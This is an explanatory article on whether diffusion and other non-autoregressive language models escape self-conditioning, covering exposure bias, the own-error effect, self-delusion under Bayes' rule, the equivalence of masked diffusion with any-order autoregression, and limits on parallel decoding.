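# Whether diffusion and other non-autoregressive language models escape self-conditioning

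## What is self-conditioning, and what would count as escaping it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a chatbot writes by drawing pieces at random according to those probabilities. Most language models write from left to right, a small piece at a time, and base each new piece on all the text before it, including what they have already written. This dependence on their own output is called self-conditioning. Diffusion language models, which are newer, start from a row of blanks or random words and fill in or revise many positions at once. Whether this frees them from self-conditioning depends partly on the model and partly on what the term means, since researchers use it in at least three ways.

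### Left-to-right generation

The pieces are tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that can have a few hundred thousand entries. For each token the network computes a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. For example, the token "Oslo" has a high probability after "The capital of Norway is" and a low one after "The capital of France is".

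Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability for a whole text, thanks to an identity known as the chain rule. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

If "Shops" has probability 0.02 as the first token, "close" has 0.1 after "Shops", and "early" has 0.3 after "Shops close", then the three-token text has probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006. This multiplication rule holds exactly for any distribution over sequences. An autoregressive model is one whose network directly supplies these factors. This makes training efficient, as Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Block Diffusion*, but it also means that writing L tokens takes L steps.

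The chain rule itself is silent on where the tokens come from. Self-conditioning enters with the loop that programs use to generate text:

1. The network reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program draws one token according to those probabilities.
3. The program appends that token to the text.
4. The network reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

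Once a sampled token is appended, it becomes part of the model's input, in the same sequence as the user's words. Every later probability depends on it, even if it was an unlucky draw.

During training on existing text, by contrast, the earlier tokens come from that text, which is mostly written by people, so the network never practises continuing its own output. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias". According to Dieleman's history of the field, *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), it was one of the flaws of autoregression that diffusion seemed to address when the first diffusion language models appeared in 2021.

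### One question, asked two ways

Imagine asking a model whether the bakery on Mill Street opens on Mondays. The model has never met this bakery's opening hours, and has only a general idea of what bakeries do. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

A one-shot probability query reads a model's next-token probabilities without sampling a token. For example, if the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no:", the network runs once and might give 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". These probabilities depend on the question and the network's training, not on any text the model wrote.

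The other way is to let the model write a reply. In three runs out of ten, the first token is "No", and the network computes everything after it from a text in which the answer is already no. The reply might then say that many bakeries close on Mondays after the weekend trade, and suggest Tuesday. A reader sees a confident answer with a reason, and nothing in the reply shows that the same network gave "yes" a 70 percent probability.

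A one-shot query conditions on the question but not on any text the model has generated. The same is true of scoring a sentence that somebody else supplies, because the network computes every factor of the chain rule but samples none of the tokens. A query that asks for a number is not necessarily one-shot. If the model writes three paragraphs of reasoning before it answers "70 percent", it has computed that figure from its own reasoning.

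The difference matters to people who want AI that predicts without acting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text that the world might produce. Given a prompt, the model infers what state of affairs probably lies behind the words and predicts what comes next. On this view, trusting a long chain of reasoning from the model means trusting, at every pass, whichever reasoner the model is predicting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a Predictor that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and within a single query no early choice of words can steer later ones. This is not a complete safeguard. The paper still lets the Predictor average over intermediate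 statements that a second component proposes, because a single pass of a network without them can be brittle. And as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, a pure question-answering system still affects the world, because people act on its answers.

### Three uses of one word

In the broad sense, self-conditioning means computing the next piece of text from text or predictions that the model produced earlier in the same generation. The model's earlier replies in a conversation also count, as long as they stay in its context. This sense describes only how the computation runs, not whether the result is good or bad, and anyone who can inspect the generation procedure can tell whether it applies.

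In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured an effect they call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. "Own-error effect" is a clearer name. Their task was deliberately simple. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it is given a word, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes.

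Even with a fixed error rate, a model is less likely to finish a longer task without a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it completes t steps with probability $p^t$, so at 99 percent per step the chance of a perfect run drops below half after about 69 steps. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a fixed error rate cannot explain. The cause could be the length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers in the chat history with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at that point, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, so larger size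 solved the problem with length but not the effect of earlier errors.

The experiment placed artificial errors where the model's answers normally appear, in the same format, and these were enough to produce the effect. It therefore shows what wrong answers in that position do, but not whether a model's own mistakes are more or less harmful than artificial ones.

In the same paper, Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out reasoning before each answer, had steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models generate from left to right and had the wrong answers in their context, so they were self-conditioning in the broad sense, but they showed no own-error effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have pushed the models toward getting the task right rather than continuing the pattern, and the reasoning they wrote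 did not refer back to the earlier answers. Removing the history from the context also helped the non-thinking models, while telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

The remaining use comes from diffusion research, where "self-conditioning" is the name of a technique that researchers promote as an advantage. *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022) introduced it. A diffusion model generates by repeatedly estimating the finished product from a noisy version of it. Ordinarily, the model uses each estimate to make the noisy version a little cleaner, then discards the estimate. *Analog Bits* passed the previous estimate back to the network as an extra input, which noticeably improved the samples. "Prediction feedback" describes this better and distinguishes it from the other two uses. A diffusion model without prediction feedback lacks "self-conditioning" in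 its field's terminology, but it may still compute each step from a draft that it wrote itself.

### Models that do not write left to right

Diffusion models are trained to reverse a process that gradually corrupts a text until nothing of it remains. To generate text, the model starts from a fully corrupted input and applies its network repeatedly. A denoising step is one pass of the network over the current draft, followed by an update of some positions. The canvas is the set of positions being refined together. The main families of diffusion models differ in what they start from and how they divide up the text.

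- Masked diffusion models start from a row of mask symbols and replace them with tokens over several steps, in any order. They are the most common kind among recent large diffusion language models, according to *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026).
- Uniform-state diffusion models start from random tokens and refine them, and any position can still change. Nothing marks which tokens are wrong, so the network has to find the errors as well as fix them.
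- Continuous diffusion models remove noise from vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the tokens, and turn the vectors into text at the end.
- Block diffusion models write blocks of text from left to right and refine the positions inside each block together. Arriola and colleagues describe the scheme as a chain rule over blocks, with a diffusion model supplying each factor.
- Older parallel translation systems predict many or all words of the translated sentence at once, in one pass or a few. Related models build a text by inserting tokens or by editing a draft.

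Work on parallel translation began before diffusion models became popular. Dieleman (2023) explains in *Diffusion language models* that translation suited parallel generation because the source sentence already determines much of the output. Research on insertion and editing continues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where a working group at the Information Extraction and Synthesis Lab (2026) studies both alongside masked diffusion.

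These families overlap, and which one leads can change quickly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared models with a billion parameters and found masked diffusion better than uniform-state diffusion by a wide margin on every measure. Yet a year later, one of the best-known open diffusion models, DiffusionGemma, was a uniform-state model. It is also a block diffusion model, because it refines canvases of 256 tokens and strings them together from left to right. Google DeepMind built it for speed, so any relief from self-conditioning is a by-product. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of about 20 tokens per pass of the network, compared with one for an ordinary left-to-right loop.

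A single network can also generate text by more than one procedure. DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model, and its finished weights can still generate one token at a time with a modest loss of quality. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes networks that can generate left to right, by block-by-block diffusion, or by drafting several tokens with diffusion and checking them autoregressively. Asking whether "a model" self-conditions is therefore a little imprecise, because the same weights can self-condition under one generation procedure and not under another.

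### Three tests for an escape

"Escaping" self-conditioning could mean any of three things, each needing a different test: the model never reads its own output, it isn't bound by that output, or it isn't misled by that output about the world.

A model passes the reading test if no step reads the model's earlier output. Output means anything carried from one forward pass of the network to a later one, whether sampled tokens or, with prediction feedback, a set of probabilities. Information flowing between layers within one forward pass does not count, because otherwise every neural network would fail. A one-shot query passes because it has no earlier output to read, while left-to-right generation fails from the second token on.

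The withdrawal test is whether a model can remove or change its earlier output. A left-to-right model can write "sorry, that was wrong", but the wrong words stay in the text and the network keeps conditioning on them. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* lists the ability to revise past tokens as a basic difference between diffusion and autoregressive models. The extent of this difference depends on the model family and the part of the text in question. It is useful to identify the point of commitment, after which a token or an answer can no longer change, or in practice no longer does. The definition includes the practical case because a procedure may permit a change that its network hardly ever makes.

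The evidence test is whether the model treats its own output as evidence about facts it has neither learned nor been given. This test probably matters most to anyone who wants probabilities they can trust.

In the bakery example, if the model has drawn "Yes", a second one-shot query might ask for the probability that the shop opens on Mondays. The draw is not evidence about the opening hours, so the answer should still be 0.7. But in the model's training texts, people who answered "yes" to such questions usually knew the shop. A network that has learned this pattern faithfully will give a higher figure, perhaps 0.95, because of a word it drew at random.

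Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and reduce it to a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances either way. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. Now the model has to choose without being told where the prize is. It rightly gives each box a probability of one half, and draws box 1. If it then conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule yields

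$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{box 1 chosen}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1,$$

because the expert never opened box 1 unless the prize was in it. The model is now certain of winning, and would have been equally certain had it drawn box 2. The correct probability is still one half. To get it, the calculation has to treat the choice as an intervention, something set from outside, which the notation do(·) marks: P(prize in 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = ½. An intervention can tell the model about what follows from it and nothing about what came before.

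The same correction applies to text. Say the user writes a token $u$, the model answers with $m$, and the user replies with $v$. Let θ stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew and the model does not. Ordinary conditioning weighs each possible θ by

$$p(\theta)\; p(u \mid \theta)\; p(m \mid \theta, u)\; p(v \mid \theta, u, m),$$

and the corrected version drops the factor $p(m \mid \theta, u)$, in which the model's own word counts as testimony. The model's word still appears in the last factor, and should. If the customer replies "funny, I was there last Monday and it was shut", that is real evidence, and making sense of it requires knowing what the model had said. A model can thus fail the reading test and pass the evidence test.

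Ortega and colleagues also simulated the problem with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the rest, and a hand-built model of an expert who favoured the best machine. When the model conditioned on its own past choices, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled mostly on a wrong machine. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it settled mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs of a toy model illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how strongly it affects a large language model.

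The problem should hardly arise under some conditions. Ortega and colleagues note that the gap between the two calculations is small when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden facts, and that it disappears when there are no hidden facts. A model that writes out the steps of a multiplication has no hidden facts to infer, because everything the answer depends on is in the question, so it can safely build on its own correct intermediate results. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) adds that the distinction only matters if the predictor has a model of the process that generates its own reports. A language model trained on human answers has something close to that, because it uses its model of how people come to write "yes" to write "yes" itself.

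## Does a masked diffusion model condition on its own tokens?

A masked diffusion model does condition on its own tokens. It fills in tokens and takes them as input on every later pass, much as a left-to-right model does, but it fills them in a different order. If the model were perfect and filled in one token at a time, the order would not affect the texts it produced.

### Training on text with gaps

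Training starts from real text. The training program picks a masking level t at random between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others. The network reads what is left and predicts the hidden tokens, using the words on both sides of each gap. Every hidden token adds a cross-entropy penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the true token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The full loss is

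$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,M}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right],$$

where M is the set of masked positions and $x_{\text{visible}}$ is everything else. At t = 0.1 only about a tenth of the tokens are hidden, and at t = 0.9 about nine tenths are. Dividing by t compensates for this, so that light and heavy masking carry equal weight on average.

In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) describe this loss as a weighted average of the losses used to train BERT, an older network that fills in blanks but has no built-in procedure for writing text. In *LLaDA MoE v2*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still used this training method, training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens.

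Masked diffusion models are as susceptible to exposure bias as autoregressive ones, because every visible token in their training comes from real text.

### Generation, pass by pass

To write a reply, a program runs the network in a loop:

1. The program lays out the prompt, followed by one mask for each position in the reply.
2. The network reads the whole row and computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at every masked position.
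3. The program selects some of the masked positions and draws a token for each.
4. The program writes those tokens in place of their masks and throws away its predictions for the other positions.
5. The network reads the updated row, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain.

The first pass receives only the prompt, so it is a one-shot probability query at every position at once. From the second pass on, the input also contains tokens that the program drew from the network's earlier probabilities. The model therefore fails the reading test immediately after its first draw, as a left-to-right model does.

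The basic sampler carries only the kept tokens from one pass to the next. Ou, Nie and colleagues showed in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) that the ideal prediction depends only on the visible tokens, not on how far generation has advanced. Their program therefore reuses the network's last output whenever a step reveals nothing new, which is common when the steps are small. Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021) that if a model takes 1,000 steps to write 256 characters, at least 744 of its passes reveal no new characters.

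The loop does not specify which positions to reveal. The original mathematical formulation chooses them at random. Moving from masking level t to a lower level s reveals each remaining mask with probability (t − s)/t, whatever the network predicts. Large models rarely work this way, because random choices give worse text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA, Dream and several other open models use a fixed rule, such as revealing the positions where the network is most confident. Under a confidence-based rule, the model's earlier tokens influence where it writes next as well as what it writes.

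For example, suppose a masked diffusion model is filling the slots in "Anna ordered [ ] and drank the [ ]", where tea and coffee are equally likely and Anna always drinks what she ordered. On the first pass, a good network gives tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each in both slots. If the program then selects the later slot and draws "coffee", the network's input on the second pass is "Anna ordered [ ] and drank the coffee", and it gives "coffee" a probability of 1 in the earlier slot.

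Here the end of the sentence determined its beginning, which cannot happen in left-to-right generation. But the dependence is of the same kind, because the model randomly sampled what Anna drank and then computed the other slot from that sample.

### Why a revealed token is frozen

In the standard masked formulation, a token becomes final when the program reveals it, because of the corruption process that the model learns to reverse. That process either leaves a token unchanged or masks it, and never replaces "coffee" with "tea". So if a partly masked text shows "tea" at some position, the original must have had "tea" there.

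Bayes' rule gives the same result. Write a for the original token and b for the visible one. At masking level t, the chance of seeing b is 1 − t if a = b, and zero otherwise. Hence

$$P(\text{original} = a \mid \text{visible} = b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once a token is visible, the model assigns all its probability for that position to that token. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a visible token as "no longer a hypothesis to be re-evaluated". This is correct during training, when the visible tokens are the originals. During generation, however, a visible token was sampled at random and may be a mistake, but the model still treats it as certain and has no step that could replace it.

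Sahoo and colleagues' model copies each visible token to the output, overriding the network's prediction at that position. LLaDA's loss has no term for visible positions, so its network can predict a different token there, but its standard sampler ignores any such prediction.

Yu and colleagues tested what LLaDA-8B would predict if the sampler allowed filled-in tokens to change. They took positions where the model had confidently filled in a wrong token and had it predict them again with that token visible. It repeated the mistake 70.1 percent of the time and predicted the correct token only 9.2 percent of the time. Allowing filled-in tokens to change is therefore not enough to make this model correct itself, which is a problem for samplers designed to revise earlier tokens.

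### Autoregression in a different order

A masked diffusion model has the same training loss as an any-order autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time in a shuffled order, conditioning each on all the tokens written so far. This loss is the ordinary autoregressive loss averaged over all possible orders. Uria and colleagues proposed it in 2014, well before masked diffusion.

With only two gaps, a and b, the proof takes a few lines. At masking level t, both gaps are hidden with probability t², and each is the only one hidden with probability t(1 − t). Multiplying by the weight 1/t and averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives

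$$\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12,$$

so all four predictions count equally, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log p(a) - \log p(b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[-\log p(a \mid b) - \log p(b \mid a)\big].$$

Regrouping the same four terms gives

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log p(a) - \log p(b \mid a)\big] + \tfrac12\big[-\log p(b) - \log p(a \mid b)\big].$$

The left bracket is the autoregressive loss for writing a first, and the right bracket is the loss for writing b first. Training on randomly masked sentences about Anna is therefore the same as training half the time to fill the earlier slot first and half the time to fill the later one first.

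For a text of L tokens, Ou and colleagues carry out the same calculation. A particular set of k hidden tokens occurs with probability $t^k(1-t)^{L-k}$, and its weight in the loss comes to

$$\int_0^1 t^{k-1}(1-t)^{L-k}\,dt = \frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!} = \frac{1}{k\binom{L}{k}}.$$

There are $\binom{L}{k}$ sets of that size, so the formula averages over the sets, and then over the k hidden tokens in each. Writing in a random order leads to the same average. When k tokens remain, every set of k positions is equally likely to be the unwritten one, and each of its members is equally likely to come next. Summing over k gives

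$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sum_{r=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(r)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(r-1)}\big)\right],$$

where σ is an order of the L positions, with all orders equally likely.

Hoogeboom and colleagues had reached the equivalence three years earlier by a more intuitive route. They treated masking as a process in time, in which each token disappears at its own random moment. These moments are independent and follow the same distribution, so every order is equally likely, and the exact times carry no information about the words. When the process runs backwards, the tokens reappear one by one in a random order.

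Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, proved the matching result for generation. In the original sampler, the network determines which token fills a masked position but not when the position is unmasked, and every remaining masked position is equally likely to be next. If the steps are fine enough, no two positions are unmasked at once, so the sampler is equivalent to repeatedly picking a masked position at random and drawing a token for it. Their sampler does this directly and runs up to 20 times faster than the original.

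Experiments are consistent with the mathematical equivalence of masked diffusion and any-order training. On a standard test of predicting English text character by character, Hoogeboom and colleagues' any-order model scored 1.43 bits per character (lower is better), and a masked diffusion model with the same architecture and 1,000 steps scored 1.45. A network that learned only the left-to-right order scored 1.35, so learning every order at once made predictions worse. Ou and colleagues trained the same network on four mathematically equivalent losses, including the diffusion and any-order losses, and got similar results.

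Later work extends the result. *Set Diffusion* (2026) relates the two losses for orders that are not equally likely, and *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) describes masked diffusion, autoregressive and block diffusion models in one framework. All the open diffusion models that *From Interface to Inference* (2026) considers, from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, use masked diffusion, so the any-order description covers a large part of the field. It does not cover uniform-state models such as DiffusionGemma, whose corruption process swaps one word for another.

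### Why order would not matter for a perfect model

Suppose that, for any set of visible tokens, the network gives the exact probability of each token in each gap under some joint distribution p over whole texts. Suppose also that the program reveals one token at a time and draws it according to those probabilities.

Take a text of three tokens, written in the order 3, 1, 2. A conditional probability is a ratio of joint probabilities, for example $p(x_1 \mid x_3) = p(x_1, x_3)/p(x_3)$. The chance of producing the text is therefore

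$$p(x_3) \times \frac{p(x_1, x_3)}{p(x_3)} \times \frac{p(x_1, x_2, x_3)}{p(x_1, x_3)} = p(x_1, x_2, x_3).$$

Everything cancels except the joint probability of the whole text. The same happens for any length and any order σ:

$$\prod_{r=1}^{L} p\big(x_{\sigma(r)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(r-1)}\big) = p(x).$$

This is the chain rule again, which holds for any order of tokens. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that a perfect model produces the same distribution of texts whichever fixed order it generates the tokens in.

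Confidence rules are a complication, because they choose the next position only after seeing the tokens written so far. The result still holds. Turok and colleagues write the probability of producing a text x in the order σ as a product of two parts, one for selecting the positions and one for drawing the tokens. With exact conditionals, the token part equals p(x) for every order. The total probability of x is then

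$$\sum_{\sigma} p(x) \prod_{r=1}^{L} \pi\big(\sigma(r) \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(r-1)}\big) = p(x),$$

where π is the probability that the rule selects a given position next. For a fixed text, the products of these selection probabilities sum to 1 over all orders, since the rule always has to select some masked position until none remain.

So a perfect model that reads its own tokens at every step produces the same distribution of texts as one that samples whole texts at once. Half of its sentences about Anna mention only tea and half mention only coffee, whichever slot it fills first. In this ideal case, self-conditioning only keeps the parts of each text consistent with one another.

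The proof covers only the distribution of finished texts. A perfect model of human writing would still fail the evidence test, because it would treat its own random "Yes" about the bakery as a knowledgeable person's answer. A masked diffusion model can also make this mistake in reverse order, by making up a reason at the end of the reply and then computing the opening "Yes" or "No" from it.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

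Learned conditionals are never exact. Suppose a network's conditionals for the sentence about Anna are exact with one exception: when the input contains "drank the tea", it gives the earlier slot a probability of 0.9 for tea and 0.1 for coffee. If the program fills the earlier slot first, the drinks always match. If it fills the later slot first, they differ in 5 percent of sentences. The network therefore has two output distributions, and the all-tea sentence has a probability of 0.5 in the first order and 0.45 in the second. Ou and colleagues note that conditionals generally disagree across orders, which matters for anyone who wants to read a probability from such a model.

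Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the total damage. They measure the distance between the model's distribution and the true one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a model that writes one token at a time in the order σ,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta^{\sigma} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}\big) = \sum_{r=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta^{\sigma}}\big[\varepsilon(c)\big],$$

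where c is the set of tokens written before step r, and ε(c) is the divergence between the network's next prediction and the true conditional, given c. The average is over contexts that the model itself wrote, not over contexts from real text. An early mistake therefore affects the total twice, through its own error and through the unfamiliar contexts it creates for every later step. Nothing in the formula is specific to diffusion. With σ set to left to right, it describes exposure bias in an ordinary language model.

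The order in which the model fills in tokens can limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues argue for an "easy-first" order, which starts with the tokens the model is least uncertain about, much as the confidence rules do. They assume that the network's errors grow with its uncertainty, which their measurements support, and derive an upper bound on the total error that gives early uncertainty the most weight. The bound suggests that an easy-first order helps worse models more, and their tests on arithmetic problems support this. The bound does not guarantee that easy-first is the best order in a given case.

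How much order matters depends on the data and on which orders are compared. Hong and colleagues say that the quality of generated text "depends critically on the generation order". Hoogeboom and colleagues found almost no effect with images, where different random orders changed their model's score by less than 0.02 bits per dimension, out of about 2.7. Two random orders of pixels probably differ far less than a random order of words differs from a sensible one.

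Perplexity gives some idea of how far current conditionals are from exact. It is roughly the number of equally likely options that would match a model's uncertainty about each token. Turok and colleagues compared small models matched in size, data and computing power. On held-out web text, a masked diffusion model using a confidence rule had a perplexity of 21.9, against 17.5 for the autoregressive model. The autoregressive model isn't perfect either, so the diffusion model's distance from the ideal must be larger than this gap.

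The proof also requires the program to draw tokens according to the network's probabilities, but many programs take the most probable token instead. The output then depends on the order in which the slots are filled, even when the network is perfect. Suppose Anna orders and drinks tea with probability 0.4, orders and drinks coffee with probability 0.35, and orders coffee but drinks water with probability 0.25. If the program fills the earlier slot first, it picks "coffee" (0.6 against 0.4 for tea) and then "coffee" again. If it fills the later slot first, it picks "tea" (0.4 against 0.35 for coffee and 0.25 for water) and then "tea" again.

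Even rounding can break this condition. Several early papers reported that masked diffusion models wrote better text than autoregressive ones, based on its lower perplexity (greater predictability) under another language model. Zheng and colleagues traced the apparent advantage to 32-bit arithmetic in the sampling code, which cut off the largest random values and so favoured tokens that were already likely. This made the text more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. With 64-bit arithmetic, the perplexity of one model's samples rose from 31 to 126. After the correction, the masked diffusion models they tested scored around 100 and comparable autoregressive models below 40. These were small models from 2024, and masked diffusion has improved much since then. LLaDA MoE v2 approaches Qwen3, a strong autoregressive model of the same size, on several benchmarks.

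Finally, the proof assumes that the program reveals one token at a time, but diffusion's main attraction is speed, which comes from revealing several at once. *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists revealing several at once as a source of error separate from the model's imperfect predictions, because tokens drawn in the same pass are not conditioned on one another. If the program fills both of Anna's slots at once, what she drinks will differ from what she ordered half the time, even with a perfect network.

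## Can a model write a passage in one step, without reading its own output?

Several models from 2026 can write a whole passage in one pass of their network, but their text is still clearly worse than what similar models write over many passes. Even a perfect masked or uniform-state diffusion model, in its usual form, can't write coherently in one pass, because it draws the tokens in each pass independently of one another. The 2026 models avoid this by computing the whole text from a random seed, so the same random numbers affect every word.

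### Why words drawn in the same pass clash

On each pass, a masked diffusion model outputs a separate list of probabilities for every masked position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two positions require 100,000 probabilities. A list covering every possible pair of tokens would require 2.5 billion, and each further position would multiply that by 50,000. No network can output such a list for a whole text, so the program draws each token from its own position's list, independently of the others drawn in that pass.

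Suppose people who answer a favour in two words write "thank you" with probability 0.6 and "many thanks" with probability 0.4. A perfect network gives the first position 0.6 for "thank" and 0.4 for "many", and the second position 0.6 for "you" and 0.4 for "thanks". If the program draws both words in one pass, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | "you" (0.6) | "thanks" (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
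| "thank" (0.6) | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| "many" (0.4) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

"Thank thanks" and "many you" make up 48 percent of the output, although neither ever occurs in the data. The amount of dependence that independent drawing loses is the total correlation, which is the sum of the words' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$C = H(\text{first}) + H(\text{second}) - H(\text{both}) = 0.97 + 0.97 - 0.97 = 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

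Entropy H measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Each of the two words determines the other, so the pair has the same entropy as either word alone.

Always taking the most probable token doesn't solve the problem. Here it would produce "thank you" every time and never "many thanks". And if people write "thank you" with probability 0.4, "many thanks" with 0.35 and "warm thanks" with 0.25, the most probable first word is "thank" and the most probable second word is "thanks", so the model would write "thank thanks".

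A second pass does solve it, as it does for Anna's drinks, because the network can read the first word before the program draws the second. (Prediction feedback can help from the second pass on, but on the first there is no earlier prediction to feed back.)

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem first. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a system that picks each word independently will also produce "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Their system first decided how many German words each English word should yield, which gave the separate word choices a common plan. They also trained it on translations by an autoregressive model, which vary less than human ones. Today's one-step models use more powerful versions of both ideas.

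### How many passes coherent text needs

The total correlation sets a limit that better training can't overcome. For a model that writes a text Y in one pass from a prompt X, the KL divergence from the true distribution is at least C(Y | X). Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, extend this to T passes. If the model draws the set of tokens $S_i$ on pass i, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[C(S_i \mid X, S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1})\big],$$

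and a model with exact conditionals reaches the bound. With one token per pass every term is zero. With fewer passes, the lowest bound that any division of the tokens can achieve stays the same or rises.

The size of the loss depends on the task, and it can be large even for tasks people find easy. Kang and colleagues calculated it for simple operations on a list of n items. Copying the list loses nothing, because the prompt determines every item. Replacing one item at random loses at most about 1.44 bits, however long the list is. Shuffling loses $n\log_2 n - \log_2 n!$ bits, which grows without limit as the list gets longer. For ten items, the loss is 11.4 bits, and the chance of a valid shuffle in one pass is $10!/10^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,800. Even if the model generates only two items per pass, about a quarter of attempts succeed.

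Large diffusion models often reveal every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, which works for some of these tasks and fails for others. In a shuffle of ten items, each item starts with a probability of 0.1 at each position, so with a threshold of 0.6 the program falls back to one token per pass and never repeats an item. When the task is to replace one random item out of ten, each position has a 0.9 probability of staying the same, so the program reveals the whole list at once, unchanged. That list is always wrong, because one item should have been replaced.

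To test these predictions, Kang and colleagues trained a version of LLaDA on the list tasks. Whenever it drew more than one token per pass, its accuracy at shuffling fell toward zero as the lists grew longer. They also built a benchmark of realistic tasks that are trivial for people and autoregressive models, and report that diffusion models did much worse on it when they wrote in parallel.

For long texts, the answer depends on whether the goal is low perplexity or a fully correct sequence. Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, proved that a masked diffusion model can get close to the best possible perplexity in a number of passes that doesn't grow with the length of the text. But getting a whole sequence right, such as a chain of reasoning, can take a number of passes proportional to its length, which removes the speed advantage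 over left-to-right generation. The results differ because perplexity averages over tokens, so a few wrong tokens barely affect it, even though one wrong token can make a whole chain of reasoning incorrect.

The perplexity result applies to artificial languages in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it, and Kang and colleagues object that the supporting experiments were also highly synthetic. The whole-sequence result can't hold for every text, since copying takes one pass at any length. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a more general bound, in which the error from drawing tokens together shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of passes. The bound is also proportional to the sum, over all tokens, of how much information each token carries about the rest. That sum normally grows with length, so longer texts again need more passes to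 keep the error of the whole text constant.

### A seed that coordinates the words

All these limits assume that the randomness comes after the network has run, with a separate draw for each position. If it comes first, one pass can be enough. Let the program draw a single number u between 0 and 1 and give it to the network as input. The network then follows two rules:

- The first word is "thank" if u is below 0.6, and otherwise "many".
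- The second word is "you" if u is below 0.6, and otherwise "thanks".

The output is "thank you" 60 percent of the time and "many thanks" 40 percent of the time, with no mixed phrases. The model doesn't use either word to choose the other. The words match because both depend on the same u, which acts as a seed for the whole text.

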